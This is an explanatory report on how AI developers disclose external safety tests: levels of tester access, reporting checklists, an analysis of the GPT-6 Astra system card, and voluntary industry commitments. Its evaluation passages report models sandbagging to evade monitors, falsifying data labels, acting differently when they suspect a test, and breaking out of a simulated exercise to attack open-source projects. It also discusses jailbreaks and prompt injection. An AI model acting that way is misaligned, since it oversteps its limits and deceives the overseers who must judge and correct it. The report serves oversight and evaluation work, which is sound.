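# How AI developers disclose external safety testing, and how questionnaires ask about it

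## What is external safety testing, and where is it reported?

In external safety testing, an AI developer lets an outside organisation run its own tests on a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Most of the interest is in pre-deployment testing, which happens before the public can use the model, while the developer can still change it, delay its release or add safeguards. The developer usually describes the tests, at whatever length it chooses, in a document published with the model.

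Testers sort their work by risk domain (the kind of harm at issue): cyber attack, biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of people, or loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. There is no agreed list of domains. OpenAI grades its models for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to do AI research), according to passages from a recent system card reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi. Outside testers often examine risks that don't fit neatly into those categories, such as scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it.

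### The documents

The oldest kind of document is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record: who built it, which uses they intended and ruled out, how they measured its performance, what data they used, and how the results differed between groups of people. The concern at the time was bias. Commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this became known only after customers were using the systems. The paper's two worked examples are a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, and it does not discuss weapons. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standard evaluation reports, notes that the model card template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

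A system card covers the system around a model as well as the model itself. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a policy document from a US Commerce Department agency, defines system cards as disclosures about how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. In practice, system cards also cover safeguards such as filters, usage rules and monitoring for abuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) is an early report of outside testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. ARC found it ineffective at these tasks. The card also reports that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of ARC's choosing) and did not have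 access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both, and that the released version had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones.

Cards have grown considerably since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, controls on use inside the company, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), misalignment monitoring and an outside firm's tests. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured evaluation. A citation to a card should therefore include the date of the version read.

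"Safety report" is the loosest of the three terms. Here it covers any longer published account of a model's risk assessment, including the transparency reports and model reports that laws and codes call for.

### Who the testers are

Some testers are government bodies, most importantly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). UK AISI tested both the cyber abilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A government tester's access can depend on politics. On 25 September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Less than three weeks later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s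 testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph story that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British and had now dropped the request.

METR is the best-known non-profit tester. It measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete on its own. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes METR's latest engagement, which consists of two assessments inside OpenAI, one on alignment and one on monitoring. The assessments focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

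Companies also sell safety testing. Gray Swan, which is named in the GPT-6 Astra card, builds automated attacks on AI systems. It supplied an evaluation of Astra for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.

Developers also recruit individual experts, usually called red-teamers, a term from security for people who play the attacker. The Financial Times (2023) found that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it over several months, and that most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4 recruits tended to have ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they tested the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried biological scenarios of their own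 devising on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI calls this "probing" and keeps "red teaming" for attacks on specific safeguards, though many others use "red teaming" for both.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two months and wants outsiders to assess how well it can hack. The steps below mostly follow OpenAI's published account, and other companies' arrangements may differ in detail.

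First the two sides sign an agreement. The tester promises confidentiality, and the contract settles payment and who may publish the results.

Next, the developer picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Testers most want to examine the version that will be released, but it often does not exist yet. OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). ARC could test only earlier versions of GPT-4.

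By default, OpenAI gives external testers the model in the form it means to release, and it gives them more access when a test needs it. For GPT-5, the organisations testing cybersecurity and biology got versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They wanted this so they could catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. OpenAI also gave testers some of its own results so that they knew where to look.

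The testing period is often short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but will struggle to build new ones, adapt old ones to the model or rerun those that broke. However, a longer period delays release and gives the developer more time to change the model. If testing starts a month before release, the results may describe a slightly different version from the one customers get.

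The tester sends its findings to the developer, and the developer responds. With GPT-5.5, for example, it took UK AISI six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak that unlocked the model's cyber abilities generally. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not run the tests needed to verify this. Transformer concluded that the public could rely only on OpenAI's claim. That slightly overstates the case, given the red-teaming campaigns, but OpenAI organised those campaigns and reported their results.

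Finally, the developer writes a summary for the system card, and the tester may publish a fuller report after the developer has reviewed it, as METR did for GPT-5. Outsiders will often read only the summary, which might be a single paragraph.

### How much the tester can touch

Two organisations that say they tested a model may have had very different access to it. The levels of access below run from shallowest to deepest.

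| Access level | What the tester has | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered interface | The product as customers will use it | What an ordinary user can obtain |
| Filters off | The same model without the separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers | Whether the model itself refuses |
| Helpful-only model | A version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests | What the model can do when it complies |
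| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on the tester's own examples | Abilities that prompting alone fails to bring out |
| Weights or internal activations | The numbers that make up the model, or those it computes while working | Abilities and deception that do not show in the answers |

Charnock and colleagues group these into three broader categories. "Black-box" access covers the first three rows, where the tester only sends prompts and reads the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets the tester read and alter the internal states. The developer can provide even this access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

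An invented example shows why the level of access matters. A developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and four testers examine the same model. The first uses the ordinary product. Its filter blocks 93 of the requests and the model refuses the other seven, so the score is zero. The second tests with the filter switched off, and the model refuses 80 tasks, attempts 20 and solves nine. The third gets a helpful-only version, which attempts every task and solves 41. The fourth fine-tunes the model on a few hundred worked solutions, after which it solves 58.

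The first three testers can all truthfully write that they found no dangerous ability, but the first has in effect measured how well the filter works. That result is useful because most people will only use the model through the filter, but it holds only until someone gets past the filter, which took experts six hours with GPT-5.5.

The fourth tester's result is arguably less relevant if no customer can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify, either because the developer publishes the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service. For a model that stays on the company's servers and that customers can't fine-tune, the helpful-only score may be the better guide, unless someone steals the weights.

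Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to dismiss because it also undermines the third tester's 41. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. This is evidence that the model has the ability, but it doesn't show that the model sandbags unprompted. Still, a tester who can read only the model's answers, or even its answers and chains of thought, can't be sure whether a model is weak or holding back. Access to activations gives the tester another source of evidence.

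Deeper access carries risks for the developer. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, and someone with access to word probabilities can work out details of the model's size and design. Supervising testers' access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with tools other industries use, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and logs of who opened what.

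### Testing, review and audit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, sorts outside assessments into three types by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The outsider might rerun the developer's tests, assess whether they measure what they are meant to (a quiz on pathogens may only measure general knowledge of microbiology), or examine the reasoning that connects the test results to the decision to release.

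Robustness means that outsiders test the same safety claim with different methods, which they choose themselves. The Frontier Model Forum includes METR's tests of autonomous AI research, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and attacks on safeguards in this category. This work generally needs more hands-on time with the model than confirmation does.

Supplementation is extra help with a developer's own testing, such as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's team. This may make the testing much better, but nobody has checked the developer's claims. A card that thanks the specialist for "working with us on biological risk" could lead readers to think that someone has checked them.

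For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish between external testers, reviewers and auditors. A tester runs its own tests on the model. A reviewer examines the developer's tests and reasoning, and may never use the model. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied with stated rules or its own safety framework.

OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss for anyone to download and modify, and wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately fine-tuned it for harm. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method and the results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The review was useful, and probably the right choice given the expense. But it should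 not count as an independent test, because the assessors saw the results of experiments that OpenAI had run.

An auditor checks whether a developer did what its framework promised. If the framework promises biological testing before every major release, the auditor looks for the dates and records of those tests. Passing such an audit doesn't show that a model is safe, because the framework may require very little, and a developer could fail even if its model is harmless. The Forum's report excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, someone who reruns a developer's tests works with the model as a tester would, but is doing a reviewer's job.

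### Why the account matters

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that AI developers still do much of the safety testing internally. An external test is one of the few sources of evidence about a new model that does not come entirely from the company selling it. However, the developer typically chooses the tester, the checkpoint, the level of access and the dates, and writes the account that most people will read.

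Two model cards could both truthfully say that an external organisation tested the model for cyber risk and found no serious concern, even if the tests were very different. One organisation might have had a month with a helpful-only version of the final model, while the other had four days with the filtered interface and a checkpoint from the spring. A reader could not tell from that statement what access each organisation had or for how long.

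NTIA found the same problem in disclosures about training data. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of sources for its first LLaMA model but described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The agency complained that such differences make models hard to compare and leave readers unable to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. It judged discretionary disclosure less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure.

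Developers sometimes publish bad news too. OpenAI reported near the top of the Astra card that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But a reader can infer very little from candour on one point about what the company left out on another.

Developers also have good reasons to withhold some details, since a working jailbreak or a detailed biology transcript could help someone cause harm. Disclosing the tester's name, the risk domain, the access level and the number of days of testing seems much less likely to help an attacker.

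## What should a report of an external test say?

In 2025 two groups of researchers proposed standards for reporting evaluations of AI models. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers for a checklist about the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it, how much access and time they had, and who paid them. It uses "audit" for any formal evaluation, including a developer's own, so most of the people it calls auditors are testers in the sense used here. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more technical and narrower. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure a model's chemical and biological abilities. STREAM has 28 questions, some of them alternatives to one another, and the researchers think it would be fairly easy to extend to domains such as cybersecurity.

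Both standards concern only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

Staufer and colleagues ask how the developer chose the testers, what it paid them and what they had to sign. STREAM has no question about who ran the test. But when a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Staufer and colleagues only suggest redacting sensitive details. STREAM's solution seems better because readers learn that somebody outside the company has seen the missing material, but it requires an outside body that is willing to sign a statement.

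The checklist below has eleven items. The right-hand columns give what each proposal asks for.

| Item | Audit Cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's name | Expertise and background, anonymised if need be | Nothing |
| Risk domain | The threats addressed, and whether the test measured ability or tendency | The threat the test bears on |
| Model version | The version, and any parts left out | The exact version |
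| Access level | Black-, grey- or white-box access, and anything withheld | The safeguards active during the test |
| Duration | Time allotted, number of testers, whether the time was enough | Time allowed for interpreting results before release |
| Information supplied | Documents, code and earlier results given to the tester | Nothing |
| Payment and other ties | Selection, pay, conflicts of interest, contract limits | Nothing |
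| Method | The set-up, and why it measures the risk | Test items, scoring, graders, prompting, human baselines |
| Findings | How to interpret the scores | Representative scores, uncertainty, number of runs |
| Tester's caveats | Limitations and assumptions | Notable disagreements over interpretation |
| What the developer changed | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither group asks what the developer changed because of the test. This is a strange omission, since a major reason to test a model before release is that the developer can still change it.

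### Why each item matters

If a report names the organisation that ran the test, rather than calling it "a leading biosecurity organisation", readers can look up its earlier work, see whether it has published its own report and ask it whether the developer's summary is fair. Staufer and colleagues would accept anonymous, aggregated details about testers' backgrounds. That seems fair for individuals who have tried to get pathogen instructions out of a model, but an organisation has much less reason to stay anonymous.

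The developer should state which risk domain each tester examined. If it lists five testers and, separately, four domains, readers can't tell whether anyone tested biology, or whether those who did had the right expertise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives each external test a heading in the chapter on its domain, with US CAISI under biology, and US CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Irregular under cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card has an "External testing" section in its introduction. Either layout can work if the card makes clear what each tester tested. Readers also need to know whether the test measured what the model can do or what it tends to do, since a model may be able to write malware but almost never do so unasked.

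Without the model version, a reader can't judge whether the results apply to the product on sale. Staufer and colleagues also ask for "obsolescence criteria", meaning the later changes that would put the results out of date. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. Someone thinking of using one would want to know which of the tests on Astra still apply to it.

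A low score may reflect a weak model or an effective filter, so readers need to know the access level to interpret it. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers who report results only from models with safeguards on.

Duration matters most when a tester finds nothing, because three days without a finding are much weaker evidence than three months. But calendar time alone can mislead, because twenty people can do much more testing in a month than two can. Audit Cards therefore includes questions about the number of testers and the time each gave. STREAM's question is instead about the time between the results and the release. If a tester delivers its findings the day before release, nobody has time to consider them carefully.

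Information from the developer can make a test better but also less independent. If a tester reads the developer's own results and then reports the same weak points, a reader who doesn't know the tester saw those results may mistake the report for an independent finding.

Payment and other ties affect how much a tester loses by giving bad news. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry used flawed research and selective funding of friendly scientists to promote its products as safe for decades. Staufer and colleagues worry about "opinion shopping", where a company picks the evaluator it expects to be lenient. A test can still be credible when the developer pays for it, since somebody has to cover the cost and a tester that works for free needs donors. But a tester on a flat fee with no further business attached has much less to lose than one whose contract comes up for renewal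 with every model. Some incentives reward bad news instead, such as a bonus for each flaw found, and Audit Cards has a question about those too.

The method can reverse a test's result, even when everyone agrees on what the model did. One of OpenAI's own tests of Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's benchmark for concern is an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers, well below the experts. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, which was 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks and tested Astra from outside, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% on this test. All three are honest ways to score the test, but a reader who sees only one figure, without its scoring rule, can't tell whether the model is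 better or worse than an expert.

STREAM is most demanding on this item. It covers the number and type of test items, the people or models that graded the answers, the prompting techniques, and the human baseline (the score that people get on the same test). It also covers changes to existing tests. For example, OpenAI converted a published set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols into open-ended ones. This was probably an improvement, but a reader who doesn't know about the change will wrongly compare the new scores with scores on the original test.

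A report should give its findings as numbers, including the number of attempts. If a tester runs a scenario 100 times and never sees the model misbehave, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%. After 10,000 clean runs, it could be as high as about 0.03%. (For zero failures in *n* independent runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) "We observed no instances of deception" could describe either result, and the difference is large for a model that handles millions of requests a day.

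The tester should write their own caveats, because a developer's limitations paragraph can be accurate and still leave out the doubt the tester cared about most. STREAM's question about notable disagreements would help by giving the developer a place to record that the tester interpreted the results differently.

Finally, an entry on what the developer changed needs to cover what the tester found, what the developer did about it, and whether the tester then tried again. The GPT-5.5 case, as Transformer described it, shows why the last part is necessary. A reader who knew only about UK AISI's jailbreak and OpenAI's fix would reasonably but wrongly assume that the institute had confirmed the fix.

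### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues applied their categories to 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and February 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside testers. They scored each report in nine categories, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. A tester who wrote that nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, could still get a 2 for review.

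The average across all categories was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the test (1.30), its scope (1.25) and its procedures (1.15). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on "integrity", which covers selection, pay and conflicts of interest (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports got any points for access and resources, only three got any for integrity, and none got full marks for either. The three that got points for integrity mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the testers. Twelve reports said something about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds. No report included obsolescence criteria.

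Reports by the testers themselves also score poorly, though developers have the most to hide. The sample includes seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes. All seven scored zero on integrity, and three of them got a single point for access and resources. So testers could fix a good part of this problem themselves, at least where their contracts allow it.

The lowest scores went to reports on DeepSeek's R1 and on a Mistral model, which scored zero in seven of the nine categories. Practice also varied a lot within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest in the sample. Since the same company produced both weak and strong reports, a fixed policy of secrecy can't explain all the weak ones.

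The researchers also interviewed ten experts and used eight of the interviews. One interviewee, who builds evaluations at an AI developer, thought reports leave out these details partly because people are short of time and partly because they believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. The interviewee also said time and other resources are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Existing rules gave evaluators little reason to try, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for reporting on access and resources, and eight called for reporting on integrity.

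These results are a rough guide. A three-point scale hides a lot of detail, and the access category combines model access, computing power and time, so a report could earn its point for any of them. The sample is also more than a year and a half old, though others have since examined newer cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. It starts from the premise that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as the national institutes, so much of the information exists in a form that outsiders can use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability.

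### The GPT-6 Astra card against the checklist

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has six passages on external tests by five organisations. Two of the passages cover tests by UK AISI, one on alignment (whether the model stays within the limits its users set) and one on monitorability (how easily overseers could catch it if it didn't). The table marks whether a reader could answer the checklist's question from each passage. An item marked "absent" may still appear elsewhere in the card or in the tester's own publications.

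| Item | Gray Swan: prompt injection | UK AISI: alignment | UK AISI: monitorability | Apollo Research: deception and sabotage | SecureBio: biology | Irregular: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's name | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Risk domain | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Model version | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
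| Access level | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated | Absent |
| Duration | Absent | Absent | Partly | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| Information supplied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Payment and other ties | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Method | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Findings | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated |
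| Tester's caveats | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Absent |
| What the developer changed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Of the 66 cells, 28 are marked "absent", and 18 of those are in three rows: information supplied, payment, and changes. OpenAI discloses a lot about results and very little about its arrangements with the testers, which is close to what Staufer and colleagues found in the older reports. Some marks are debatable, especially the choice between "partly" and "stated", but any marker would mark those three rows the same way.

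The Apollo Research passage shows how much the circumstances of a test can matter. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI also reports that Apollo had only three days, with a readable chain of thought for two of them, and that at one high reasoning setting the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, but a reader who saw only those rates could have taken them as evidence that Astra was well aligned.

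Even this passage has gaps. OpenAI gives a rate of misbehaviour for only one of Apollo's six test environments. It describes the version tested as "near-final" and "representative" without saying who judged it representative. Access to the previous model can also matter, as well as access to the new one. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

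UK AISI's alignment test put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, the model went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unflattering result with the counts, which show how common the behaviour was and how far a clearer instruction reduced it. An important caveat is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced what the model did.

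In the monitorability passage, UK AISI explains that it had limited testing time and could not complete its agentic tests, where the model works through a task over many steps. Saying how much time it had would have been much more useful. If the institute had four days, it might have finished the tests with a slightly later release, but if it had two months, the tests are probably just hard to build.

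The passage on Irregular's test has the opposite problem, with plenty of results but very little about the test conditions. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts got a different result when they set Astra to work on a browser with up to 64 copies of the model as helpers. After 29 hours it had an exploit that worked on a build lacking some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had broken into the official release. OpenAI doesn't say in the passage whether Irregular gave the model that much time or that many helpers, so a reader can't tell whether Astra was incapable of breaking into a hardened target or the test was too limited to show that it could. The omission matters little here because OpenAI classed Astra as Critical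 for cybersecurity anyway, but it would be serious if a developer used the same null result to argue that its model was safe.

SecureBio's passage is the clearest about access. The organisation tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards, and OpenAI specifies which checkpoint produced the main scores. Two of STREAM's authors came from SecureBio, which may help explain this clarity. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions that its own virology test uses 322 questions from SecureBio. There is nothing wrong with that, but it makes OpenAI's virology result and SecureBio's less independent than they appear under separate headings. SecureBio's passage doesn't mention the connection.

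It isn't clear who ran the Gray Swan test. OpenAI writes that "we" ran the evaluations in collaboration with Gray Swan, and then that Gray Swan evaluated the model. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, down from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the 1,810 attacks came from Gray Swan's attack arenas in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so the people who devised them had probably never practised on Astra. Attackers who can adapt to the model may do better, and it would have helped if Gray Swan had said so.

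### Three levels of detail

Developers' descriptions of external tests fall roughly into three levels, and each supports different conclusions.

The least informative kind of report is a statement that the developer consulted external experts. The opening overview of the Astra card has a similar sentence, in which OpenAI attributes its confidence in the model's resistance to jailbreaks partly to a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing". That sentence covers only one item on the checklist, the risk domain, and only partly. A reader can conclude that, according to OpenAI, somebody outside the company did some testing. "Consulted" would justify even less, since a company can consult an expert without giving them access to the model. Such claims are also hard to contradict, because they don't identify a particular organisation that could object.

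A report is considerably more useful if it names the tester and the domain tested, as the headings of the GPT-5.5 card do on their own. A reader can then judge whether the tester is competent in that domain, search for its own report, and expect it to complain if the developer made the test up. Readers can also see which domains have no reported external test. In the Astra card's chapter on AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports five evaluations of its own and no external one, so its conclusion that the model stays below the High threshold appears there without any outside check. A name and a domain don't support any conclusion about the model, because "Irregular tested the model for cyber risk" is true whether Irregular was alarmed or reassured. A famous tester's name can also improve the product's reputation when the test results don't justify it.

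A summary that includes access, method and numbers lets a reader begin to draw conclusions about the model, as long as those conclusions include the test conditions. The SecureBio passage supports the conclusion that Astra answered 57.8% of the virology questions it didn't refuse, with OpenAI's production filters off. It doesn't show that customers can get those answers, since customers face the filters. The Apollo passage supports the conclusion that label falsification was rare in one simulated task, but not that Astra is honest.

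A clean result needs more supporting detail than a failure. If a tester gets a working exploit out of a model, the model can produce one under those conditions, and it hardly matters whether this took three days or thirty. When a tester finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the access level and duration matter most in cards that report clean results.

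## What have developers promised to publish?

Seven American companies made a set of voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen companies from around the world made another at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Both sets mention outside testing but don't include a promise to name the testers, so a developer can leave a tester's name out of a system card without breaking these promises.

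A developer can promise to have outsiders test a model without promising to tell the public about the test. It could also disclose that a test took place without publishing who ran it or what they found.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of which concern external testing. In the first commitment, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming" for all major releases of models within scope, including by "drawing on independent domain experts". They also promise to give significant attention to risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. In the sixth, they promise to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, which should include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

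In these commitments, the companies promised to test and to publish findings, but not to report outsiders' findings separately. A company could hire three biologists, combine their results with its own staff's, and publish one paragraph covering both. It also has some discretion over the most alarming results, because it has to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is responsible. In the first commitment, the companies also promised to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures". A description of those procedures should arguably mention that outsiders took part, but it could do so without naming them.

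The document's introduction is stronger than the list. In it, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to submit their systems to external testing and make the results public. Someone who read only the introduction would think the companies had promised to publish every external result. The White House also issued a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. According to the fact sheet, the testing would happen before release, and independent experts would do part of it. The numbered commitment on red-teaming doesn't specify when. An Associated Press story published the same day, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

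The scope clause may exclude many models. The July version covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model since then has been within scope. If it means the day of release, a company whose best model ranks fifth in the world could release a better one that ranks third without having promised an external test or a public report. The September version for eight more companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it would include the third-ranked model. Neither version covers a cheap model that is weaker than the company's best, even if far more people use it.

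The companies intended these promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Now that the European Union and some American states have AI laws, a company could argue that some of the promises have lapsed.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially made the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

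In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies affirm that they will follow current best practices, including external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". In commitment I, they promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Commitment VII is a general promise of public transparency, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit to society. The companies should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

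Commitment VIII is the most relevant to external testing. The companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking whether they follow those frameworks. These are roughly the jobs of testers, reviewers and auditors. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders took part, although it would then have trouble explaining why it had done no external red-teaming.

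The word "how" in the Seoul commitments should require companies to disclose more than the fact that outsiders were involved. But the companies did not promise to publish the tester's name, the access level, the duration or the results. The Seoul commitments are better than the White House commitments on the role of outsiders but worse on findings. The Seoul list of best practices repeats the promise to report capabilities and limitations but omits the results of adversarial testing.

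| What the companies promised | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes, for major releases within scope | Yes, as a current best practice |
| Disclosure that outsiders took part | Arguably, as part of the red-teaming procedures | Yes, with an explanation of how |
| Testers' names | No | No |
| Findings | Yes, but with no separate account of outsiders' findings | Only through the general promise of transparency |

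*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper about the Seoul commitments, lists information that companies could share, including which outside bodies they have contracted for evaluations and red-teaming, what resources those bodies have, and how many weeks or months they will get. A promise to share these details would have been much easier to check. As the title suggests, it also matters who receives the information, since a company could tell a government all of this and tell the public nothing.

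### The safety frameworks

At Seoul, the companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. In a framework, a company sets out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it will do to avoid them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares such frameworks. One common element is accountability, which METR describes as an intention to have internal and external oversight of how well the company carries out its policy.

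This kind of oversight is closer to auditing than to testing, so a promise of it gives little assurance that an outsider has tried to get the model to help with a biological weapon.

Framework promises are also easy to revise, because each company writes its own. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approaches as long as they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers are prominent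 advocates themselves.

That finding about pauses also matters for what an external test can achieve. If a company has promised to stop at a threshold and a tester finds that its model has crossed it, everyone has a clear reason to demand that the company stop. Without such a promise, the company can publish the same result and carry on.

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

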